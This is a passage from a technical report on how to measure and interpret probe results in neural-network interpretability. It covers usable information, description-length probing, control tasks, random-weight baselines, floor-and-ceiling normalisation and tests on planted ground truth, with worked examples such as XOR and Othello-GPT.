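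A logistic probe computes a score $z = \alpha u + \beta v + \gamma$ and turns it into a probability that $t = 1$. Write $z_{uv}$ for the score in each case. Whatever the weights,

$$z_{00} + z_{11} = z_{01} + z_{10} = 2\gamma + \alpha + \beta$$

The probe needs low scores in the two cases on the left, where $t = 0$, and high scores in the two on the right, where $t = 1$. But both pairs have the same average, which we can call $s$. The log-loss is convex, so moving the two scores of a pair away from their average can only increase the pair's loss. The best the probe can do is to give every case the score $s$, and its loss is then

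$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{s}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{-s}) \ge 1 \text{ bit}$$

The minimum is at $s = 0$, where the probe predicts 50% in every case. Its usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

A linear threshold still gets three of the four cases right: the rule "predict 1 if $u + v > \tfrac{1}{2}$" fails only when both bits are 1. No linear rule can get all four, because of the equal sums above. If the family also allows a separate probability on each side of the threshold, this rule gives $t = 1$ a probability of 0 when both bits are 0 and 2/3 otherwise. The loss falls to 0.69 bits, which leaves 0.31 bits of usable information. Linear probes on the same activations can therefore give 0 bits, 0.31 bits or 75% accuracy, depending on how the probe is defined and scored.

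A probe with one hidden unit can solve the problem completely. Let the unit compute $a = \max(0, u + v - 1)$, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Then $u + v - 2a$ equals $t$ in all four cases. The probe can bring its loss as close to zero as desired by making its predictions more confident, so the usable information is 1 bit.

If a later layer keeps $u$ and $v$ and writes $u \oplus v$ as a third coordinate, a logistic probe can put all its weight on that coordinate.

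| Measurement | Earlier layer: $u$, $v$ | Later layer: $u$, $v$, $u \oplus v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Logistic probe, log-loss | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Best linear threshold, accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Probe with a hidden layer, log-loss | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The logistic probe detects a change between the layers and the nonlinear probe doesn't, and both results are correct. The XOR can be recovered at both layers, but a weighted sum can recover it only at the later one. Disc colour in Othello-GPT has the same structure, since a product of two signs is an XOR with the bits written as ±1.

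Some results would indicate errors. If a probe with a hidden layer obtained 0.4 bits at the earlier layer, the fitting procedure would have missed a better probe in the same family. If a logistic probe obtained 0.2 bits at that layer on held-out data, either the sample was too small or the bits were not fair and independent.

The rise from 0 to 1 bit shows that the later layer made the XOR linearly readable. It doesn't show that training produced the change, because a hidden unit with random weights can resemble $a$ by chance.

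### How much effort a probe needs

Usable information assumes that the researcher can find the best probe in the family, but real probes learn from limited examples. Two representations with the same usable information can differ greatly in how many examples a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this difference in their measurement. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

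In the version called online coding, Alice sends a first small block of $t_1$ labels at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on what Bob has received. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, which costs few bits if the probe predicts it well. They retrain on the larger set and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels:

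$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights learned from the first $t_i$ examples, and $t_S = n$. A representation from which a probe learns quickly gets a short code. The other version, variational coding, charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[C(\theta)\right]$$

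Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the learned distribution $\beta$ given $\alpha$. The second term is the average over $\beta$ of $C(\theta)$, the number of bits needed to send all the labels using a probe with weights $\theta$.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, an older language model whose layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every context. They compared part-of-speech tagging with a control task in which each word has a randomly chosen tag. The table shows their results for a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

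| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / control | Variational code: real / control | Online code: real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, while both codes are much shorter for the real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, which layer 0 identifies, but the real tag of a word such as "love" also depends on its context, which layer 0 lacks. The accuracies therefore rank the tasks as expected from mutual information, and the code lengths reflect the bits needed to memorise a separate arbitrary tag for each word. Voita and Titov go too far when they conclude that description length is correct and accuracy is not.

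Description length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of ten probe settings, while the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. Layers 1 and 2 swapped accuracy rank between random seeds (97.48% against 97.31%, then 97.38% against 97.48%), but their code lengths remained clearly different.

The two codes mostly agreed with each other, which surprised Voita and Titov because earlier work on images had found variational codes much longer than online ones. In further tests on seven language tasks, they compared the trained ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. Both codes were shorter for the same version in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at layer 2, where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version (54.3 thousand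 bits against 56.8 thousand), but the online code was shorter for the trained version (55 thousand against 65 thousand).

### Curves instead of single scores

Validation accuracy and description length both depend on dataset size. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows this by plotting a probe's expected held-out loss $L(n)$ against the number of training examples $n$. Validation loss is the height of the curve at one value of $n$, and description length is the area under the curve up to $n$. As $n$ grows without limit, the curve for a sufficiently flexible probe approaches a height that determines mutual information.

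A larger relative of the XOR example illustrates the problem. Each input has $d$ random bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in a fixed, secret subset is odd. One representation is the label, flipped with probability $\alpha$, and the other is the raw bits. With $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the noisy label gives 90% accuracy from the start and never improves. On the raw bits, a probe that solves linear equations performs at chance until it has seen 100 linearly independent examples, after which it makes no errors.

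With the noisy label, the description length grows by about 0.47 bits per example once the probe knows the noise rate. With the raw bits, it grows by 1 bit for each of the 100 independent examples and then stays at 100 bits. The noisy label therefore has the shorter code until about 213 examples. Between roughly 100 and 213 examples, accuracy favours the raw bits and description length favours the noisy label, even though the representations, labels and probe are the same. Whitney and colleagues report that rankings also depended on dataset size in their experiments on real data.

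In the sentence-encoder study by Eger and colleagues, rankings shifted between 2,000 and 100,000 examples. Some of this instability was probably noise, but some may reflect real differences, because one representation can be better than another at one size and worse at the other.

Whitney and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what loss $\varepsilon$ counts as solving the task, then reporting either the number of examples needed to reach it or the area between the curve and $\varepsilon$ (the surplus description length). Neither measure depends on the size of a particular dataset, and a representation that never reaches $\varepsilon$ fails. The result still depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. In the example, the noisy label reaches a loss of 0.5 bits almost at once and the raw bits need about 100 examples, but only the raw bits ever reach 0.2 bits.

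Probes can also be compared by their complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as the sole criterion. Judging probes only by accuracy leads back to the result that the sentence already contains all the information. But when they allowed only very simple probes, they got the absurd result that a code that merely identified each word beat BERT on part-of-speech and grammatical-relation labelling. Word identity is the most useful single clue in these tasks, and a very simple probe cannot exploit much else.

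They propose instead plotting the best accuracy that probes achieve at each level of complexity. A probe is on this curve, or frontier, if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For probes of different types, they shuffle the training labels and measure how many the probe can memorise. The area under the frontier summarises a representation in one number, but they recommend always showing the curve too.

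They also object to treating description length as free of such choices. The variational code depends on the distribution $\alpha$ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and a researcher can choose one under which a favoured kind of probe takes few bits to encode. The stability that Voita and Titov found across probe settings doesn't remove this dependence.

### What samples can establish about mutual information

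Mutual information has a statistical problem as well as a conceptual one. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes $N$ samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information. They require the bound to be valid with probability at least 0.99 for every possible distribution. For $N \ge 50$ they prove that, whatever the data, with probability at least 0.96 the procedure returns no more than

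$$2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

With 100,000 samples the limit is 28 nats, or about 40 bits. To certify 100 bits, a researcher would need roughly 90 trillion samples.

The proof replaces a distribution that has an enormous number of possible outcomes with a substitute that keeps the most common ones and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited set, for a total of a fixed multiple of $N^2$ outcomes. A sample of size $N$ will seldom contain any of the rare outcomes twice, so the pattern of repeats looks alike under both distributions. The substitute's entropy is at most the logarithm of its number of outcomes, which grows only like $2 \ln N$. A procedure that must be valid for the substitute cannot return more than that, and it cannot distinguish the two distributions from the sample, so the same limit holds for the original. The limit also applies to mutual information because,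 for discrete variables, mutual information never exceeds entropy.

The theorem is not much of an obstacle to ordinary probing. The mutual information between an activation and a part-of-speech tag cannot exceed the entropy of the tag, which is under 6 bits for the 45 tags in Voita and Titov's data. The theorem's limit is above 18 bits even with 50 samples. The limit becomes a problem when researchers try to measure how much information a layer retains about an entire sentence or image, which may be hundreds of bits. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating such values as a difference between two cross-entropies. This avoids the limit, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

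Even for a small set of labels, a probe gives only a lower bound on mutual information. A better probe might score higher, so a low score cannot show that mutual information is low. It can still be good evidence that usable information is low, because that claim is only about a stated family of probes. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the log-probabilities are bounded and the family is not too flexible, the bound on the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the data halves it.

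### Which methods should agree

We can also ask whether different methods estimate the same quantity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the quantity each implicitly estimates.

| Method family | Examples | Implicit estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Saliency maps, SHAP | Sensitivity of the output to the input near one example, or an input's contribution relative to a chosen baseline |
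| Probing | Linear probes, logit lens | Existence of a linear boundary between activations with and without a concept |
| Intervention | Activation patching, causal tracing | Effect on the output of replacing an internal state |
| Decomposition | Sparse autoencoders, principal components | Factors that best satisfy a reconstruction objective under constraints |
| Methods with identifiability conditions | Distributed alignment search, sparse shift autoencoders | Structure recovered up to stated ambiguities, if the assumptions hold |

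Estimators from the same family can give different answers even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a model computes XOR as $f(u,v) = u + v - 2uv$ and the input is $(1,1)$. A saliency map uses the gradient, which is $-1$ for each variable. SHAP averages the effect of adding each variable to a baseline over every possible order. From the baseline $(0,0)$, adding $u$ first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its contribution is 0, as is that of $v$.

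Two probes should agree on the amount of usable information if they share a target, a population of examples, a predictor family and a scoring rule. They need not find the same direction in the activations, because several directions may predict the label equally well. Two patching experiments should agree if they replace the same activation with values from the same source and measure the same output. Joshi and colleagues note that the replacement's source, strength and method of insertion can all affect the result.

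A probe and an intervention need not agree. In the XOR example, if no later part of the network uses the third coordinate, a logistic probe still obtains 1 bit from it, but patching it doesn't change the output. At the earlier layer, a logistic probe for the XOR obtains 0 bits, but if the network's answer is the XOR, replacing $u$ with its opposite always reverses that answer. A sparse autoencoder also need not produce an XOR direction at that layer, since $u$ and $v$ are enough to reconstruct the activation.

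The last family, sparse shift autoencoders, has an explicit theoretical limit on how much its results may vary. These autoencoders learn from pairs of examples that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the concepts vary in enough different combinations, the method is guaranteed to recover them except for their order and scale, so two successful runs should match after reordering and rescaling. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method is not guaranteed to separate them. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the network uses what the method recovers. Testing that again requires an intervention.

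This classification is hard to apply to published work because most papers do not name an estimand. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of 47% to 54% could suggest a stronger causal conclusion than the method supports, depending on how they treated conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models classified the claims under human oversight, and their agreement on claim strength was moderate (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are rough. A verb such as "encodes" can describe either a probe's score or the effect of an intervention, so a reader who wants to compare two findings will often have to work out the estimand from the procedure.

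## What must a probe score be compared with?

A researcher who has settled the estimand still needs a baseline to judge whether a probe's score is high. Researchers usually compare the score with chance, but beating chance rules out very little. A part-of-speech probe can beat chance because the network marks nouns and verbs, but also because the probe memorised a tag for each common word, because any network of the same shape would preserve information about the input words, or because the wording of the input reveals the answer. Testing each of these alternative explanations requires a different comparison.

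### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a baseline for how well a probe can score by memorising. The real task was to label each word in an English corpus with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they picked a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how often the tags occur, and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "run" is assigned the adjective tag, for example, it is labelled an adjective in every sentence.

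Grammar doesn't help the probe predict such labels, so it has to recognise each word from its activation and remember that word's tag. It can only guess on words that were missing from its training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo above its word vectors.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
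|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have got much of its accuracy by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably increase selectivity. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

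Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so its slightly higher score may come from easier access to word identity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Stanford NLP's summary of the same work, says the result reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better but does not answer it.

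The objection to selectivity is that it counts access to word identity against the probe, although that access also depends on the activations. Suppose two layers mark parts of speech equally well, but word identity is easier to read from one of them. A probe on that layer will have higher control accuracy and therefore lower selectivity. Selectivity also penalises a probe for being good at extracting information that the activations contain.

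*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It was therefore the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, which measures this gap, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels, which fails whenever an activation identifies the word.

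This makes selectivity more useful for choosing between probes on one layer than for ranking layers. Reporting both accuracies is more informative than reporting only their difference. Description length is an alternative that needs less tuning. Voita and Titov used it to distinguish real tags from random ones even with a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective.

A control task tests only for the shortcut that its labels preserve, and the relevant shortcut may be something other than word identity, such as position. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among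 states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but destroys any other link between state and label. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Shuffling labels across inputs is a different test, though papers often describe it with the same words. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gave each input sequence the labels of another. The control probes stayed at the baseline of 0.50 on parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd), while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. This shows that the real score is not a fluke or a leak in the scoring. It is weak evidence about memorisation, because no rule links one sequence to another's labels, so even a huge probe would stay at the baseline on held-out data.

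### Networks with random weights

Besides changing the labels, as a control task does, researchers can keep the labels and remove what the network learned. In an ELMo example from the Stanford summary, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on a baseline in which random weights replaced the trained part that adds context. Accuracy alone showed no benefit from training, but selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity there.

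*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of points tested, it found points in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

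For a neural network, the researcher keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and runs the whole analysis again. After doing this for $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none of them matches the trained network. If five do, it is 6/101, or about 0.06. The test is valid for any $B$, but a small $B$ limits how low the p-value can go. At least 20 random networks are needed to get below 0.05.

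The paper applies the test to linear probes on three tasks, each with 100 random networks:

- Sentiment. Probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. None of the layers differed significantly from the random networks, though the later ones trended upwards.
- Parts of speech. Again every layer looked good against a simple baseline, but only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
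- Places. The target was the latitude and longitude of named places, and the random versions of Pythia-160m kept their trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

Probes do so well on random weights because these weights don't erase the input. They give each word its own arbitrary vector, and a probe can learn which vectors tend to go with praise or with nouns. Comparing a probe's score with its score on random weights therefore measures what training added, not whether the information is there, and the paper warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack part-of-speech information. The sentiment result comes from only 1,000 sentences, so it is weak evidence that training added nothing.

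The paper describes the improvement in $R^2$ as slight, although it is 25 standard deviations. A slight improvement can be that many standard deviations if the random networks all score nearly the same, so the figure shows that the gain is real but not how large it is.

Other methods have the same weakness. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders return apparently interpretable directions even in transformers with random weights. To treat such directions as evidence of what a network learned, a researcher would therefore have to show that the trained network yields more of them, or better ones, than the same network with random weights.

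A fully random network differs from the trained one in many ways, so the gap between their scores does not show what training changed. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, copied one property at a time from trained weights to random ones. In image classifiers, they measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Copying the singular vectors, which are a weight matrix's input and output directions, raised the score in 11 of 13 models. Copying the singular values, which set how strongly the matrix amplifies each direction, tended to lower it. A comparison with a fully random layer combines these opposite effects into one number. The sign of the difference between trained and random layers rarely depended on the probe. It was the same for the linear decoder and the widest nonlinear one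 in 18 of 20 cases.

A researcher can create some nulls with almost no extra work, by rotating the activations at random, resetting a single block, or using a partly trained checkpoint. The null has to suit the claim. A random rotation is a sensible null for a claim that particular neurons carry the information, but it is useless for a claim about decodability, because an ordinary linear probe's weights can rotate too, leaving its best score unchanged.

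### Four ways a finding can fail

Comparing a probe's score with its score on a random network exposes some false findings, but not all. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which appeared in this report's earlier cases.

Estimation error is variation between seeds, samples and settings, and it includes failing to correct for multiple comparisons. One example is the hallucination probe whose AUROC changed between two runs. Ordinary statistical methods deal with this kind of error.

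Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when researchers used linear probes for disc colour in Othello-GPT. The remedy is to report the error that remains after the best fit.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The neurons that predict hallucination had this problem, since other neurons could take their place. The paper gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input $x$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. To test whether $A$ explains the behaviour, a researcher switches off $B$ and finds that the output is still always right. But $B$ passes the same test when $A$ is switched off, and the two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Setting $A$ to 1 while $x$ is 0 makes the output 1, which an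 explanation based on $B$ alone gets wrong. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out $A$ alone in the same way. Comparing the network with a random one wouldn't help here, because it's already clear that the network has a mechanism.

The last kind is a mismatch between the quantity being estimated and the claim, such as reporting linear decodability as evidence that the network computes something. Random networks are most useful for detecting this mismatch. If a network that has learned nothing gives the same score, the score can't support a claim about learned computation.

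### What activations add to a baseline

A random network is an indirect way to ask how much the input already gives away. A researcher can also put the input's obvious features into the comparison directly. John Hewitt and colleagues proposed doing this in 2021 under the name conditional probing. As *How High Is 0.6?* explains, they fitted one probe to a baseline $B$ and another to the baseline and the activations $h$ together. The difference is the usable information that the activations add:

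$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, h)$$

For a numerical target and squared error, this is proportional to the gain in $R^2$. The baseline was the network's embedding layer, which gives each word the same vector regardless of context.

Separate probes on the baseline and a later layer measure how well each predicts the target alone, so comparing their scores can understate what the later layer adds to the baseline. Suppose the target is $w + c$, where $w$ depends on the word, $c$ depends on its context, and the two are independent with variances of 3 and 1. The baseline embeddings hold only $w$, and a later layer has discarded $w$ and holds only $c$. Separate probes get an $R^2$ of 0.75 on the embeddings and 0.25 on the later layer, which suggests only a loss of information. A probe on both together gets 1.00, so the later layer adds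 0.25 to what the embeddings provide. Hewitt and colleagues found that deeper layers carry more information beyond the embeddings than comparisons of separate probes had suggested.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.25 is impressive if the most that anything could add is 0.30, and less so if it is 0.90. Pranjal Garg, the independent researcher who wrote *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore adds an upper reference point. The researcher first declares a restricted set of inputs, $O$, that should not count as evidence of the computation in question. The floor is the best $R^2$ that any predictor can reach from $O$:

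$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The ceiling, $\rho_I^2$, has the same definition with the full input $I$ in place of $O$. By the data-processing inequality, no probe can beat the ceiling, apart from sampling error. A probe can fall below the floor, however, because a network may discard or scramble what $O$ contains. The distance between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the fraction of it that the probe recovers:

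$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg's results for scGPT, a network trained on the activity of genes in single cells, show how much this can matter. The target depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells, and the floor uses only the depth of the measurement. On one dataset the probe's $R^2$ was 0.81 and on another it was 0.57, which looks like a large difference. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and both ceilings were 0.97. The fractions recovered were

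$$\frac{0.81 - 0.60}{0.97 - 0.60} \approx 0.57 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.57 - 0.13}{0.97 - 0.13} \approx 0.52$$

Most of the difference between the raw scores came from the data.

### A score that fell because the data changed

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task where the reference points can be calculated exactly. Study $i$ reports an effect $x_i$ and the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of its sampling error. The true effects also vary between studies, with variance $\tau^2$, which the network is not given and must infer from the spread of the results. The best weight for each study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. $O$ was the list of sampling variances, and $I$ contained both those variances and the reported effects.

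Garg then tested the networks on data with much more sampling error than in training. The table gives the results for the largest network.

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On unfamiliar data, the raw score fell by more than a third and the network's prediction error rose twelvefold. This does not show that the representation broke down, because the probe recovered about the same share of what was available. The small rise in that share, from 0.78 to 0.82, is well within the variation between random seeds.

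Headroom can shrink because the target barely depends on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the input contains little information about that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Here the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.35, so most of the loss came from the noisier studies containing less information about $\tau^2$.

Conditional probing alone would have been misleading. With linear probes, the gain from adding the activations to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also roughly halved, so the ratio of gain to headroom stayed at 0.95.

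### The Othello board, with and without flips

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known probing studies. Othello-GPT is the clearest case because the list of moves determines the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. We only have to decide the floor, which is how much of the board a reader could guess without following the rules.

Garg used three baselines, each with more information than the last. The simplest uses only the square's position and the number of moves played. The next adds the last four moves. The richest uses which player, if any, placed a disc on the square and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, so the gap between this baseline's accuracy and 100% is due entirely to flips. Always guessing the most common label gives 46% accuracy.

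The table shows the floor for each baseline and the share of the headroom above it that each probe recovers. The floors were almost identical for the mine/yours and black/white labels.

| Baseline | Floor | Linear, black/white (74.5% accurate) | Nonlinear, black/white (89.2%) | Linear, mine/yours (98.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
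| Plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a baseline predictor that ignores flips. That predictor was nonlinear, but a linear one on the same baseline still reached 0.76. In conditional probing, adding the activations to the richest baseline lowered linear accuracy by 0.001 for black and white but raised it by 0.18 for mine and yours. Linear probing therefore gives strong evidence that the network tracks flips when the labels are relative colour (mine and yours), but no evidence when they are absolute colour (black and white).

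The 45% for the nonlinear probe is less informative than it looks. Garg fitted the probes to about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study, and describes their accuracy as a lower bound. The original nonlinear probe got about 98.3% of squares right. Set against the same floor, that would be

$$\frac{0.983 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} \approx 0.92$$

The low figure is probably due more to Garg's smaller training set than to any weakness in the original finding, although more data might also raise the baseline.

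### Places, truth and users

For the other three studies, the floor was the score of a predictor trained on fragments of the text, using only the probe's own training data. The fragments were sequences of two to four characters, plus single words and word pairs for the longer texts. The ceiling is unknown, because nobody can say how well a perfect reader could locate a town from its name, so Garg set it to 1. The table shows some of the results, with $R^2$ for places and accuracy for the rest. Ranges cover different model sizes.

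| Target | Floor | Published probe | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 70% to 77% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −17% to 4% |
| Truth, tested on a new topic | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to Llama-2 to recover the coordinates of named places. Spelling alone can predict much about a place's location, since names carry traces of language and region, but the probes clearly do better at the scale of the world. They don't clearly do better in New York, where the best published score lies inside the confidence interval for spelling alone (0.29 to 0.37). The strings naming places there often contain a borough name or a number, which gives clues to location. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but the larger model's better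 score could equally come from better use of those clues.

Marks and Tegmark's study of truth shows why transfer to new data is a useful test. On statements that one number is larger than another, a predictor based on text fragments predicts truth with 99% accuracy, so we learn almost nothing from a probe trained and tested on them. But when Garg trained the same predictor on number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it fell to chance, while the published probes scored 0.97.

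Transfer can also push a floor below chance. A predictor trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the clues are reversed. The normalised score is meaningless in this case, so Garg compares the raw scores. The published probes got 0.07 and 0.55, both of which are poor.

In the last study, Chen and colleagues used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. All the probes for reading these attributes scored within the floor's confidence interval. Language models wrote the conversations under instructions to play a user with the attribute, so the text contained the answer by design. The 27% for gender means very little because the headroom is only 0.08, and a two-point difference between probe and floor is a quarter of that. These results can't establish whether the model represents its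 user.

### What the comparisons leave open

The floor depends on what the researcher counts as simple. In the Othello table, the same linear probe for black and white recovers either a third of the headroom or a negative amount, depending on the baseline. A cruder version of the flipping rule would make an even richer baseline and raise the floor. Sometimes the choice matters little. In a chemistry model, the recovered headroom for one target fell only from 0.86 to 0.82 across four nested baselines. Garg recommends stating the baseline before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several nested baselines when no single choice is obvious.

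Estimating the reference points introduces errors. A probe looks better than it should if the estimated floor or ceiling is too low. In the simulated studies, the exact ceiling was 0.82, but a linear predictor on input features that Garg chose reached only 0.63. With linear estimates of both reference points, a linear probe with an $R^2$ of 0.60 appears to recover 95% of the headroom. With the exact values, it recovers about 73%. Setting an unknown ceiling to 1 makes a probe look worse than it should, which is why Garg treats the normalised scores for the language models as approximate.

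None of these comparisons shows that a network uses what a probe finds. In the experiment with shifted data, the share of recovered headroom held steady while the network's error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal predictor that knows $\tau^2$. We can't tell from the probe scores whether the network failed to use information that its activations still held, or whether the ideal predictor's advantage grew because $\tau^2$ had become harder to infer.

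## How do estimators perform where the right answer is known?

Baselines show what a method returns when the property of interest is missing. To learn whether the method would find the property if it were there, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can build the property into artificial activations, train a small network on a task that requires it, or fine-tune a language model to behave in a known way. Researchers are usually less certain about what they have planted in more realistic cases.

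### Activations built by hand

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied how language models represent words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged the activations for each word $i$ in each class $c$ and split the average into four parts:

$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is what the uses of "walk" have in common, and $\beta(c)$ is what verbs have in common. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is whatever remains, such as anything specific to "walk" as a verb.

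A remainder also collects noise. If sampling error adds a vector $e$ to the estimate, its squared length averages $\|\gamma\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e\|^2$, which is above zero even when there is no interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore divided the sentences into two halves, estimated the interaction in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\gamma + e_1)\cdot(\gamma + e_2)\right] = \|\gamma\|^2$$

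The errors cancel on average because they are independent. The researchers redrew the halves 200 times and counted an effect as present if its 95% interval excluded zero.

The method was tested on activations generated without a network, so the true size of each component was known. The 252,000 runs varied in the number of words and classes, the width of the activations, the number of observations and the amount of noise. When the data contained no interaction, the method reported one in 5% to 6% of runs, close to the 5% expected with a 95% interval. With 24 observations per word and class and at least 768 dimensions, it detected planted interactions in essentially every run. The median estimate was 0.032 for a true share of 0.030 and 0.101 for a true share of 0.100. Individual estimates could be further off, and for a true share of 0.20, about one run in forty gave 0.30 or more.

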